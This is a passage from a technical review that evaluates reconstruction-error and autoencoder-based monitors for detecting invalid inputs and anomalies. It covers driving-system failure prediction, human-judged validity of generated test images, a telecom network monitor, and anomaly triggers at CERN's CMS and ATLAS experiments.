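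*MarMot* (2023) compares its own monitor with SelfOracle's four autoencoders. According to the paper, estimating uncertainty with MC-Dropout requires a network with at least one dropout layer and about as much computation as running several separate networks. An autoencoder has neither requirement and works with any driving network.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) casts doubt on whether the internal signals are worth the extra effort. The study used recorded drives to examine LaneSegNet, which draws a map of the lanes around the car, and VAD, which plans the car's path. Advani, Hogale and Kumar trained small networks to predict each system's large errors, once from its internal state and once from signals observable from outside. The external signals were the lane map for LaneSegNet, and the car's motion, the driving command and the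 planned path for VAD.

| Information available to the monitor | LaneSegNet, AUROC | VAD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| Outputs and other observable data | 0.825 | 0.924 |
| Both together | 0.811 | 0.917 |

The observable data predicted errors better than the internal state in both systems, and adding the internal state didn't measurably help. The VAD figures are partly circular, because the error is the distance between the planned path and a human driver's path, and the planned path is part of the monitor's input. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with errors that depend on surroundings missing from that input. The observable data again better predicted contact with the edge of the road, with an AUROC of 0.818 against 0.780 for the internal state. For passing within a metre of another road user, both scored about 0.70.

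These monitors learned from labelled errors, which SelfOracle does not need. The method in the study most similar to reconstruction error is a novelty score, which measures how unusual the internal state is compared with the training data. Its AUROC was as high as 0.729 for LaneSegNet but only 0.50 and 0.53 for VAD, at or barely above chance. VAD's mistakes on ordinary roads were no more common in unfamiliar scenes than in familiar ones, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have helped.

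In one test by Advani and colleagues, monitors reached an AUROC of up to 0.925 at detecting planned paths that pointed in the wrong direction by more than 10 degrees. Most of this high score came from recognising turns, much as SelfOracle's may come from recognising rain. Such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so the driving command alone (for instance, to turn) gave an AUROC of 0.795. On strongly curved paths, all the monitors were close to chance.

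### SelfOracle on collisions with other cars

The tracks in the Udacity simulator have no other traffic. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) tested SelfOracle on collisions between cars, using Baidu's Apollo, a complete driving system, in the CARLA simulator. In one scenario, vehicles cut in front of the car on a motorway. In the other, the car crosses an intersection without protection from oncoming and crossing traffic. A monitor should raise an alarm in the last three seconds before a collision.

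They compared SelfOracle with two rules that need no training. Time-to-collision uses positions and speeds to estimate when two vehicles will collide, and responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) checks whether the car keeps a safe distance. Their own monitor, FusionMonitor, reads the messages between Apollo's modules, such as detected vehicles and planned paths, and is trained on simulated collisions. The table gives the percentage of frames in those last three seconds that each monitor flagged, at two target false-alarm rates per frame.

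| Monitor | Motorway, 5% | Motorway, 1% | AUROC | Intersection, 5% | Intersection, 1% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 23.1 | 0.0 | 0.711 | 21.6 | 1.6 | 0.663 |
| RSS | 31.8 | 10.8 | 0.688 | 26.9 | 10.3 | 0.668 |
| SelfOracle | 30.6 | 8.3 | 0.782 | 52.5 | 23.5 | 0.903 |
| FusionMonitor | 47.0 | 17.6 | 0.872 | 76.3 | 54.3 | 0.965 |

Although SelfOracle only measures how unfamiliar an image is, it clearly beat both rules at the intersection, perhaps because another vehicle looks unusually large when the car is about to hit it. On the motorway it was no better than RSS at either threshold. FusionMonitor beat it everywhere, but FusionMonitor had 33 collisions to learn from in the first scenario and 110 in the second, while SelfOracle had none. Cheng and colleagues then searched the simulator for situations in which FusionMonitor was wrong and retrained it on them.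 On the motorway this raised its detection rate at the 5% false-alarm target from 47.0% to 53.9%.

The false-alarm rates were close to their targets. The published precision and detection rates imply that SelfOracle flagged about 4.4% of safe frames on the motorway and 5.1% at the intersection for a 5% target, and 0.8% and 1.1% for a 1% target. Cheng and colleagues set the thresholds using safe scenarios but don't say whether these were separate from the test scenarios. If they were not separate, the rates were bound to be close to the targets.

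The share of collisions with at least one flagged frame is easy to misread. With a 5% target false-alarm rate, SelfOracle flagged at least one frame before 97.3% of the motorway collisions, and FusionMonitor did so before 81.3%. But the last three seconds before a collision contain about 59 frames, and if each had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, 95% of collisions would get a warning by luck. Flags on real video tend to cluster, so the true figure for luck would be lower. When Cheng and colleagues required ten flagged frames in a row, SelfOracle warned of 12.0% of the motorway collisions (3 of 25) and FusionMonitor of 34.7%, so many of SelfOracle's warnings were evidently brief.

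The warnings also came late. When a warning required three flagged frames in a row, SelfOracle's average warning came 1.10 seconds before the collision on the motorway and 1.67 seconds before it at the intersection, compared with 2.31 and 2.48 seconds for FusionMonitor. Alarms more than three seconds before a collision did not count, so no average could exceed three seconds. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers about 15 metres in 1.1 seconds.

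## Comparison with human judgements of validity

In a driving simulator, researchers can compare each alarm with the crashes that follow. Developers who use reconstruction error to filter test images have no such record, so they have to ask people whether an image still shows something in the network's domain. Few studies have compared human judgements with a detector's results on the same images.

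### Why invalid tests are a problem

When a generator alters a picture until the network makes a mistake, the failure is useful only if the picture is still readable. Unreadable failures are more common when the network is good, because readable pictures that it gets wrong are harder to find. In an earlier study with human assessors, Riccio and Tonella found that failures were more often invalid for a high-quality network than for a poor one.

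Dola and colleagues measured how common invalid tests are, using their VAE method DAIV to classify each test as valid or invalid. They ran three test generators on eight networks, four for MNIST digits and four for SVHN house numbers. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels in directions that make an error more likely and activate more of the network's neurons. DeepConcolic adapts a technique from ordinary software testing that combines symbolic analysis with real runs of the program.

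DAIV rejected 42% of the tests on average, but the rate varied widely. It rejected every DeepConcolic image. For DLFuzz, it rejected between 36% and 46% of the digits made for three of the networks and under 1% of those made for the fourth. For DeepXplore, it rejected more than 90% of the images made by covering part of a digit with a small patch and less than 1% of those made by blacking out small squares.

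Invalid tests also distort neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test drives above a set level. In a small digit network with 52 neurons, 100 valid DeepXplore tests activated 36 neurons, 100 invalid ones activated 35, and the two sets together activated 42. A tester who relies on coverage would therefore keep the invalid images. But some of the increase may come from running twice as many tests, since Dola and colleagues don't show what another 100 valid tests would have added.

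Invalid tests covered at least as much as valid ones in 72% of comparisons across all networks, generators and four versions of the coverage measure. A third of these comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which produced no valid tests, so its invalid tests covered at least as much by default. Without DeepConcolic, the share is 38 of 64, or 59%.

The 42% also depends on which model is used to judge validity. When Dola and colleagues replaced the VAE with PixelCNN++, it rejected all of DLFuzz's digits and more than 60% of its house numbers, whereas the VAE had rejected at most 46% of the digits and 20% of the house numbers. Both models had separated digits from clothing almost perfectly when Dola and colleagues set the thresholds, but this poorly predicted how they would classify altered digits.

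Dola and colleagues then added the VAE's score to DeepXplore's search, to find images that fool the network and that the VAE scores as similar to its training data. The combined search produced more than five times as many valid digit tests, and the average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. However, the same VAE guided the search and decided which tests were valid, and no person checked them. A search that maximises a detector's score will find images the detector wrongly accepts, if there are any.

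### Five generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella asked people. They took five generators of three types:

- DeepXplore and DLFuzz, which alter pixels.
- Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, which alter the internal code of a generative model and let the model draw the picture.
- DeepJanus, which converts a digit into a vector drawing, moves its control points and draws it again.

Each generator made 100 misclassified images from MNIST and 100 from SVHN, all starting from images of the digit 5. All except DeepJanus also made 20 from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, starting from photographs of pizza. The total was 1,080 images.

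The detectors were DAIV and SelfOracle. Their VAEs had very similar designs and were trained on the same images as the classifiers. For DAIV, Riccio and Tonella used the same stand-ins for invalid inputs as Dola and colleagues on MNIST and SVHN, and used celebrity faces for ImageNet. They set SelfOracle's ε to 0.01%.

Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing site, accepting only workers who had a good record and passed an attention check. Two people looked at each image and either chose a category or answered that it showed nothing of the right kind. Riccio and Tonella kept an image only if both people agreed on whether it was valid. That left 478 of the 500 MNIST images, 366 of the 500 from SVHN and 70 of the 80 from ImageNet.

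The rule for counting votes is looser than the paper's definition of validity, which requires that a person can label the image with confidence. If one person read a scrawl as a 3 and another read it as a 5, both readings would count as votes for "valid". The comparison also omits the 166 images on which people disagreed, which are probably the hardest to judge.

The next table gives the share of images on which each detector's result matched the human judgement, averaged over generators as in the paper. The last row, which is not in the paper, shows the score of a filter that accepts everything.

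| | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 83% | 76% | 87% | 82% |
| DAIV | 67% | 70% | 87% | 75% |
| Accepting every image | 96% | 81% | 87% | 88% |

Mean agreement with human judgements over both detectors and all three image sets is 78%, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But most of the images were valid, so a filter that accepts every image matches human judgements more often than either detector does.

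### The 78% as false alarms and misses

The paper's counts of agreement and disagreement can be added up over generators and sorted into false alarms and detections.

| | Valid to people | False alarms, SelfOracle | False alarms, DAIV | Invalid to people | Caught, SelfOracle | Caught, DAIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 459 | 60 | 138 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| SVHN | 296 | 47 | 78 | 70 | 29 | 40 |
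| ImageNet | 64 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 819 | 107 (13%) | 216 (26%) | 95 | 29 (31%) | 40 (42%) |

SelfOracle rejected 136 images, of which people judged 29 invalid. It missed the other 66 of the 95 images that people judged invalid, or about 70%. DAIV caught more of the invalid images but raised twice as many false alarms.

All 29 invalid images that SelfOracle detected were house numbers generated by DeepJanus. DeepJanus draws these in black and white, so they look very different from the colour photographs in SVHN. SelfOracle rejected 75 of the 76, including all 46 that people could read, and the one it accepted was invalid. Among the images from other sources, it rejected 61, all of them valid, and accepted all 65 invalid ones.

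DAIV was no better at telling valid images from invalid ones made by the same generator. Its 40 detections were all 30 of DeepJanus's invalid house numbers and 10 (63%) of DeepXplore's 16, but it also rejected every valid house number from DeepJanus and 60% of those from DeepXplore. Both detectors could recognise the output of certain generators, but neither could tell which of those images were invalid.

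SelfOracle did worst on DeepXplore's digits. It flagged 60 of the 75 that people could read and none of the 18 that they couldn't. Each of the 18 therefore had a smaller reconstruction error than all 60 flagged digits, so it could have a larger error than at most 15 of the 75 readable ones, and the AUROC is at most 0.20. Changing ε would move the threshold without changing this ranking.

SelfOracle's false-alarm rate of 13% is 1,300 times its target of 0.01%, but the target applies to nominal images, and an altered image is not nominal even if people can read it. The gap therefore does not show that the threshold was badly calibrated. MNIST's test set is also too small to confirm the target, since even zero false alarms on its 10,000 images would only show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.03%.

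Some of these counts are small. Only six ImageNet images were invalid, so catching none of them is compatible with a detection rate of up to 39%. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for DLFuzz. According to its count of agreements, SelfOracle accepted all 99 digits that both people judged, but according to another table it accepted only 85% of DLFuzz's digits. If the 85% figure is right, there were at least 14 more false alarms.

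In the study, people judged all 99 of DLFuzz's digits valid, but DAIV rejected 59 of them. Many of the images behind Dola and colleagues' 42% were therefore probably readable but unfamiliar to the VAE.

### Background noise and incoherent photographs

Riccio and Tonella trace the MNIST false alarms to the background, which is completely black in every training digit. DeepXplore and DLFuzz can change any pixel and often leave the background slightly grey. A person ignores this, but the VAE has learned to reconstruct the background as black, so every grey pixel there adds to the error. On a scale from 0 to 1, a background that is 0.1 too bright over all 784 pixels adds as much squared error as turning eight pixels from black to white, which may be enough to close the gap in a 5 and make it a 6 if those pixels are in the right place.

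DeepXplore's lighting change also turned some digits almost entirely black or white, so nobody could read them. A nearly black picture is easy to reconstruct, and Tong and colleagues' autoencoders also accepted a black image as a digit. This probably explains why some of the 18 unreadable digits passed.

On ImageNet, the detectors made the opposite error and accepted pictures that humans called invalid. Sinvad made pictures with convincing textures but no coherent object, which Riccio and Tonella describe as an incoherent patch of disparate elements. The two assessors agreed on only ten of Sinvad's 20 pictures, and called four of those invalid. Both detectors accepted all 20, because a VAE trained on such a varied collection can reconstruct almost any picture from familiar local features. DAIV's VAE also reconstructed many of the celebrity faces used as stand-ins for invalid inputs, so their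 scores overlapped with those of the ImageNet photographs and no threshold separated the two.

Riccio and Tonella suggest training the VAE on images with imperceptible noise and adding information about meaning, possibly collected from people. Training with noise would probably remove many MNIST false alarms. It would not help catch the unreadable digits, and it carries the risk that led Stocco and Tonella to drop shaded and brightened images from their driving monitor's training.

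### Valid images with the wrong label

A generator treats the original label as correct even after changing an image. If it turns a 5 into a readable 1, the image is valid and the network's answer of 1 is correct, but the generator records a failure. Riccio and Tonella therefore also checked how many of the valid images still belonged to their original class.

| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
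|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 92% | 79% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 99% | 50% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 58% | 9% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 93% | 9% | not tested |

A validity filter helps little with Sinvad's house-number images. The two human judges agreed on the validity of 74 images and called 67 valid, but only about six of those still showed a 5. SelfOracle accepted all 74. Even a perfect detector of invalid inputs would have removed only seven images and left about 60 whose label had changed. Reconstruction error can't detect the changed labels, because the VAE reconstructs a well-drawn 1 as accurately as a well-drawn 5.

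*XMutant* gives a second comparison between SelfOracle and people. It uses SelfOracle as its automatic check because of the agreement Riccio and Tonella reported, and it reuses their trained model. Its generator moves the control points of a digit's outline in the areas the classifier relies on most. SelfOracle accepted about 95% of the misclassified digits. Ten people recognised about 90% as digits, but only about 70% as the digit the generator started from.

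The 95% is hard to interpret because the paper describes SelfOracle's threshold in two ways. In one place it gives ε as 0.05% and claims this matches the original study, which used 0.01%. In another it gives the threshold as 95%, which would make ε 5%. The altered digits raised alarms at a hundred times the rate expected for real digits if ε was 0.05%, and at exactly the expected rate if ε was 5%.

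Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared VAEs, generative adversarial networks (GANs, trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real) and diffusion models as sources of test images, all with the same search method. They used no automatic validators, arguing that these check only whether an image resembles the training data and ignore whether its label has changed. Instead, 364 people judged the images, again with two people for each image. The table gives totals across the three types of model for the runs with the larger search step.

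| Task | Misclassified images | Valid to both people | Valid with the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 282 | 175 (62%) | 90 (32%) |
| SVHN house numbers | 244 | 78 (32%) | 27 (11%) |
| CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles | 195 | 88 (45%) | 46 (24%) |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 186 | 167 (90%) | 78 (42%) |
| ImageNet pizzas | 197 | 179 (91%) | 122 (62%) |
| Total | 1,104 | 687 (62%) | 363 (33%) |

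Only a third of the apparent failures were clearly mistakes by the network. For teddy bears, changed labels were a much bigger problem than invalid images. Diffusion models gave the most usable tests for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and GANs did so for digits and house numbers.

### Power-grid photographs

Ghobari and colleagues studied the images that SmartInside AI uses to test its fault detector. The company took 847 photographs of equipment on utility poles and used a diffusion model to add rain, fog or snow at three intensities, which gave 7,623 pictures. Two trained labellers compared each picture with its original and rejected it if equipment was missing, new objects had appeared or the picture was badly distorted. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ghobari and colleagues discarded the pictures on which the labellers disagreed.

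The company's experts then checked whether the remaining acceptable pictures preserved their labels, meaning that a cracked insulator stayed cracked and an intact one stayed intact. Of the 6,493 pictures in the final set, 54% were valid.

The second set consists of 1,574 altered CIFAR-10 pictures from earlier work by Hu and colleagues. People saw each picture for at most 200 milliseconds and decided whether it showed a car. A picture counts as valid if the majority gave the same answer as for the original, and 81% of the pictures were valid.

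Their method, HiL-TV, computes 13 measures for each picture. Most compare it with its original, for example pixel by pixel or through the features of a pretrained network, and one is the loss of a VAE trained on the original photographs. The procedure is a loop:

1. People label a first batch of pictures as valid or invalid.
2. A simple classifier, such as a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), learns to predict these labels from the 13 measures.
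3. The program accepts the classifier's verdict on every picture where its confidence is high enough.
4. People label a few of the remaining pictures, the classifier trains again, and the loop repeats until no pictures remain.

Accuracy averaged 97% over both image sets, with people labelling a quarter, half or three quarters of the images. Without the labelling loop, the same 13 measures were about 7.5 points less accurate. The VAE's loss alone was another 15 points lower, at about 75%. Calling every image valid would be 54% accurate on the power-grid set and 81% on CIFAR-10, or 67% on average, so the VAE's loss is about eight points better than no filter.

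Ghobari and colleagues describe this baseline as Riccio and Tonella's method, but it doesn't use SelfOracle's threshold. They tried thresholds in steps of 0.001 on the labelled pictures and kept the most accurate one. This gives the VAE an advantage that an engineer with only nominal data wouldn't have. A threshold from a fitted Gamma tail could have been more accurate on those pictures only if it fell between two steps, so it would probably have done worse on the other pictures.

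The VAE's loss had almost no correlation with human judgements of validity (0.02 for the power-grid pictures and −0.09 for CIFAR-10). The similarity between a picture's pretrained features and those of its original had a correlation of 0.78 with these judgements on the power-grid set, but 0.01 on CIFAR-10. The strongest correlation for any of the 13 measures on CIFAR-10 was −0.28.

Ghobari and colleagues blame the VAE's design, which they took from earlier studies and didn't adapt to the photographs. The task itself may matter as much. The VAE isn't given the original picture, so it can't detect that a crack has disappeared. It was trained on photographs without artificial weather, so even a convincing snow scene differs from its training data. A complete white-out is invalid but easy to reconstruct.

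The loop also requires a lot of human work. To reach 96% accuracy, people had to label 19.5% of the power-grid pictures and 49% of the CIFAR-10 ones, and to reach 99% they had to label 43% and 82%. These accuracies count the hand-labelled pictures as correct. When people labelled 19.5% of the power-grid pictures, the classifier was wrong on about 5% of the rest.

### Generators that stay near the training data

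Another approach is to build validity into the generator, so that there is less to filter. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied a simple way to do this with StyleGAN, a type of GAN. The generator draws a picture from a code w, and before drawing, the program pulls the code towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Setting ψ = 1 changes nothing, and smaller values give more typical images. For each value of ψ, 25 MNIST test cases were collected and shown to people.

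| ψ | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid to people | 44% | 48% | 64% | 56% | 80% | 68% |
| Diversity of the valid images | 0.194 | 0.224 | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.152 | 0.143 |

Pulling codes towards the average made more of the digits readable but reduced their variety. With 25 images per setting, the best setting is uncertain. All of these images had passed an automatic screen for classifier confidence and similarity to the starting picture, but people still rejected 14 of the 25 generated from unaltered codes.

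Any filter that favours typical images, including one based on reconstruction error, faces the same trade-off.

*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) describes LATTE, a program that also works with codes. It encodes a picture and moves the code part of the way towards the code of a picture from another class. It then replaces the result with the nearest entries in a learned list of codes, so the decoder receives only codes it was trained on. LATTE divides the path into ten steps and stops at the fifth, because beyond that the pictures increasingly resemble the other class.

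To check that its pictures keep their meaning, LATTE measures how far their DINOv2 features move from those of the original. On MNIST the average distance was 0.112, compared with 0.135 and 0.159 for two earlier generators. These distances rank the generators, but they don't establish that a person would still give a particular picture its old label. LATTE counts any change in the network's answer as a failure, and Duan and colleagues warn that such a change is not necessarily an error.

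In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) allow for the correct label to change when an image is altered. Their program, Detect, alters one visual feature at a time using a StyleGAN trained on the same kind of data as the network under test. If the network detects glasses, its answer should change when glasses are added but not when the eyebrows are darkened. Detect uses a vision-language model to identify which features matter to the task and to relabel the altered images.

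In Riccio and Tonella's study, SelfOracle accepted all 440 images generated by Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, although people agreed that 26 of them were invalid. Both generators use models of the training data, so their images almost necessarily resemble that data, and a reconstruction-error filter adds little. Detecting the invalid images requires judging what they mean.

Vision-language models could be cheaper judges than people, but they don't always agree with each other. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) used several of them to judge pictures with artificial weather, and the kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.37 to 0.69. The highest value equals the agreement between Ghobari and colleagues' two labellers. Google's Gemini accepted the most real photographs (99.4%) and the fewest altered ones (43.8%). The study had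 no human judges, so it can't show whether the altered pictures Gemini rejected had real defects or would have been acceptable to people. It recommends using the scores only to rank methods.

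## Use on real equipment and networks

Invalid inputs are rare on working equipment, and hardly anybody labels them. Operators can count and investigate alarms, but they seldom learn what the detector missed. Field use therefore provides good evidence about false alarms and the work they cause, but not about misses.

### A monitor for a national mobile network

*Scalable Context-Aware Graph Attention for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Large-Scale Mobile Networks* (Malacarne, Hoel-Høiseth and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built by researchers at the telecom company Telenor and partner institutions. The monitor runs live in a national operator's packet core, which sets up data sessions, and reads 205 counters from each of two gateway hosts every five minutes. The researchers also ran it on hourly data from about 12,000 radio sectors, the areas that base-station antennas cover. One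 shared neural network handles all the sectors because maintaining thousands of separate ones would be impractical.

The neural network reconstructs a window of recent readings and also forecasts the next ones. The score is the average of the two errors, so reconstruction error has only half the weight. Each measure on each network element gets its own threshold. With the 13 radio measures the paper lists, there are about 156,000 thresholds, too many for anyone to inspect the histogram for each one.

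The thresholds come from reconstruction errors on validation data recorded after the training data. This is sounder than using training errors, as SelfOracle does, although the validation data are also used to decide when to stop training. The validation data are unlabelled, so they may also contain faults, which would raise the thresholds.

For each element and measure, the program fits an exponential distribution, whose only parameter is the mean error ē. The threshold is

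θ = −ē · ln(1 − p)

Malacarne and colleagues call p the target tail probability, but in their formula it is the share of nominal errors below the threshold. Under an exponential distribution, the share above the threshold is exp(−θ/ē), which equals 1 − p by the formula, so the target false-alarm rate ε is 1 − p. For ε = 0.1%, p is 0.999 and θ is 6.9 times the mean error. An engineer who took the name literally and set p to 0.001 would get a threshold of a thousandth of the mean error, and the monitor would flag 99.9% of nominal readings.

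Even the correct setting produces many false alarms at this scale. The two gateway hosts supply about 118,000 readings a day and the radio sectors about 3.7 million, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean about 120 false alarms a day from the hosts and 3,700 from the sectors.

### Why an exponential distribution

The team compared the likelihood of exponential and Gamma fits, including on held-out data. The Gamma fit had slightly heavier tails on the radio data, but the team judged the improvement too small to justify a second parameter in a system that had to be simple and stable. An exponential is a Gamma with shape 1, so a heavier tail means a shape below 1, which makes the exponential threshold too low. If a measure's errors had a shape of 0.5, an exponential threshold set for a 0.1% false-alarm rate would flag 0.86% of nominal readings.

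They also tried extreme value thresholds on a public dataset of 12 measures from a live mobile network, where experts at the network's operations centre had labelled the incidents. The exponential thresholds gave the higher F-measure on 9 of the 12 measures, averaging 0.654 against 0.488 for the extreme value thresholds. This supports the simpler exponential rule as a practical choice, but an F-measure doesn't show which rule came closer to its intended false-alarm rate. The scores also seem to be the paper's event-level ones, on which a detector that flags every time step gets about 0.67.

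### Why the team dropped the VAE

Malacarne and colleagues adapted an earlier design, MTAD-GAT, by replacing its VAE with a deterministic autoencoder. Because a VAE decodes a random draw, the same reading can get different errors on different passes. A VAE also has a term that pulls codes towards the prior, and the weight of that term has to be tuned again and again if the monitor needs regular retraining. With a VAE, the full system had a validation loss about 2% higher on the packet core data and 21% higher on the radio data, though lower loss on nominal data doesn't prove better detection.

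The alarm counts on the public dataset are stronger evidence. They cover 87 days and all 12 measures combined, with 70 labelled incidents. All four systems use the same rule for setting thresholds. DC-VAE is an earlier detector designed for this dataset.

| System | Alarms | Flagged time steps | Flagged steps that were anomalous | Anomalous steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTAD-GAT, with VAE | 133 | 445 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
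| The same, with a weaker pull to the prior | 337 | 991 | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| DC-VAE | 567 | 1,268 | 10.3% | 11.0% |
| The team's system | 389 | 1,163 | 11.7% | 11.5% |

Changing one training weight increased the number of alarms from 133 to 337, even though the threshold rule stayed the same. The team's system raised 31% fewer alarms than DC-VAE and flagged slightly more of the anomalous steps.

That is still about 4.5 alarms a day for fewer than one labelled incident a day. At most 136 of the 389 alarms, or 35%, can have overlapped a labelled incident, because only about 136 of the 1,163 flagged time steps were anomalous. The paper reports a higher event-level precision of 58%, apparently because that score gives credit for near misses. Some of the alarms that overlapped no labelled incident may still have been real, since the paper describes labels in this field as subjective and often incomplete.

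The system also flagged 7 of 25,143 time steps for one measure and 453 for another, and only about 15 of the 453 were anomalous. Using the same p for every measure therefore doesn't produce the same alarm rate. This would be expected if an exponential distribution fits some measures much better than others.

### Who deals with the alarms

The engineers who used the monitor cared less about accuracy than about whether an alarm led to a useful decision. They considered a precision of 60 to 70% acceptable if the false alarms were easy to inspect. They also liked that the monitor detected small shifts across many counters, which fixed limits on single counters would miss.

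The program sorts each error into one of five priority levels and adds up the levels over all elements and counters. Instead of reading each alarm, engineers watch the total for peaks, look at the counters behind a peak, and treat a low background of scattered alarms as normal. In effect, they apply a second threshold by eye, and the overall achieved false-alarm rate depends on it as much as on p.

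In one of the five incidents the paper describes, alarms at about 30 sites in one area were traced to a fault at an outside company that carried the network's traffic. In another, the monitor picked up rejected requests from visiting foreign phones before any customer complained. In a third, a new platform cut off long calls too early. In a fourth, a public warning message woke so many phones at once that it overloaded part of the network.

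The fifth was a planned change that permanently raised one counter. The alarms were correct in that the readings were new, but nothing needed fixing. Somebody had to recognise the new level as normal, and such a counter keeps triggering alarms until the network is retrained or the threshold recomputed. The team recommends scheduled retraining or watching the errors for drift, and lists automatic retraining as future work.

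Retraining can change which readings a model flags. On six radio sectors, the team compared models trained on one sector each with a model trained on all sectors. Of all the readings that either model flagged, both flagged only 45 to 50%. Malacarne and colleagues found that training runs with different random starting points varied about as much. Recomputing the thresholds after retraining can restore the number of alarms, but engineers may get quite different alarms.

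### Recording unusual collisions at CERN

At the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, bunches of protons cross about 40 million times a second, and the CMS experiment can store only a tiny share of the results. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (Gandrakota, 2024) describes the two filters, called triggers, that select which events to keep. The first runs on custom hardware, decides on each event within four microseconds, and passes on about 100,000 a second. The second runs on ordinary processors and keeps about 1,000 a second.

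Most triggers select events with signs of particular particles, but CMS has added two that select anything unusual. This reverses the usual purpose of a validity check, because the experiment keeps the flagged inputs and discards most of the others. A false alarm wastes recording capacity, and a missed event can be lost for good if no other trigger selects it.

AXOL1TL is a VAE that takes as input the momentum and direction of up to 18 jets and particles, together with the missing energy. Because the hardware has limited capacity, the 2024 version ran only the encoder and did not compute a reconstruction error. It scored each event by how unusual its code was, using Σ μⱼ², the part of the VAE's penalty term that grows as the code moves away from the prior. According to Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, the 2025 version uses the squared reconstruction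 error. For most kinds of simulated new particle, it accepts more events than its predecessor at the same total rate, but the developers also added a new feature extractor, so the new score may not account for all of the improvement.

CICADA takes as input a map of the energy in 252 regions of the detector. Its developers trained an autoencoder with about 300,000 weights, then trained a network with about 4,000 weights to predict the logarithm of the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Kennedy (2025), in *CICADA*, reports that the small network separated simulated signals from ordinary events better than the autoencoder, which was "too good" at reconstructing events. Bouman and Heskes describe the same failure, and the small network's cruder approximation of the score reduced it.

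### A threshold set by a recording budget

Neither trigger needs a fitted distribution. *Testing a Neural Network for Anomaly Detection in the CMS Global Trigger* (2023) describes how the developers ran AXOL1TL on randomly recorded events, estimated how many events per second each threshold would let through, and chose a set of thresholds from those estimates. This is the percentile method with a limit on events per second in place of the target false-alarm rate ε.

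*Anomaly Detection in the CMS L1 Trigger with AXOL1TL* (Quinnan, 2025) lists five thresholds, with targets of 1,000, 400, 200, 100 and 10 events a second. The looser thresholds help with monitoring, the middle one sends events to storage in a reduced form, and the strictest leads to full recording. The table compares the three strictest with what AXOL1TL collected in 2024, according to the CMS Collaboration. The 2024 rates are rough estimates that assume the recorded data represent about 2.7 million seconds of collisions at the collider's usual intensity.

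| Threshold | Target per second | Events recorded | Per second | Events no other trigger selected | Per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 200 | 4,216 million | 1,500 | 738 million | 270 |
| Tight | 100 | 2,617 million | 960 | 318 million | 120 |
| Very tight | 10 | 948 million | 350 | 48 million | 17 |

The total rates are far above the targets, but the rates for unique events, which no other trigger selects, are fairly close. The targets therefore probably count only unique events, since only these use extra capacity. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, puts this extra load at less than 1% of the first filter's output.

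At the medium threshold, AXOL1TL flags roughly 0.004% of all events. A fitted Gamma distribution could easily be wrong by a large factor at that level, but CMS can instead count false alarms in its abundant nominal data. Claiming a rate of 0.001% at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent nominal events, and a single run from 2016 contains 1.99 million random ones. Once the trigger is running, CMS can also check the flag rate at any moment. That rate is very nearly the achieved false-alarm rate, because unusual events are so rare that nearly every flag is a false alarm in the statistical sense.

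ATLAS, the collider's other large general-purpose experiment, started more cautiously. Its anomaly trigger, GELATO, began running in May 2025 (Pearkes, 2025). It uses a VAE-based score in the first filter and an autoencoder in the second. Giacalone reports that the first filter passes 1 event a second and the second passes 0.1, against eventual targets of 500 and 10.

### When the beam changes

Each crossing produces many collisions at once, which physicists call pileup. Pileup falls as the beams lose protons over several hours. Both triggers give busier events higher anomaly scores, so a fixed threshold gives a rate that changes with pileup. Quinnan reports a strong dependence on pileup for AXOL1TL, whose 2023 training data came from collisions with a pileup of 62. Kennedy reports that CICADA's rate varied by up to about 20% with pileup and with corrections to the energy measurements, and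 that the developers have since updated the model to make it less sensitive.

In *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment*, the CMS Collaboration (2026) concludes that the triggers need continuous monitoring and periodic retraining, and that rate-controlled thresholds made live use possible. If the scores drift upwards, the trigger only wastes some capacity, and operators can see it happening. A downward drift is harder to notice because the detector just looks quieter while the trigger misses more anomalies.

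Emami, Tosciri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC*, propose a controller that resets thresholds at regular intervals to hold the trigger rate steady. They tested it with one conventional trigger and one anomaly trigger, on simulations and on CMS data recorded in 2016, but not on the live experiment. An adaptive threshold is less dangerous here than in a car because new particles would be far too rare to change the overall rate, so the controller would not raise the threshold in response to them. A detector fault that raised every score could still push up the threshold and cause the trigger to miss interesting events.

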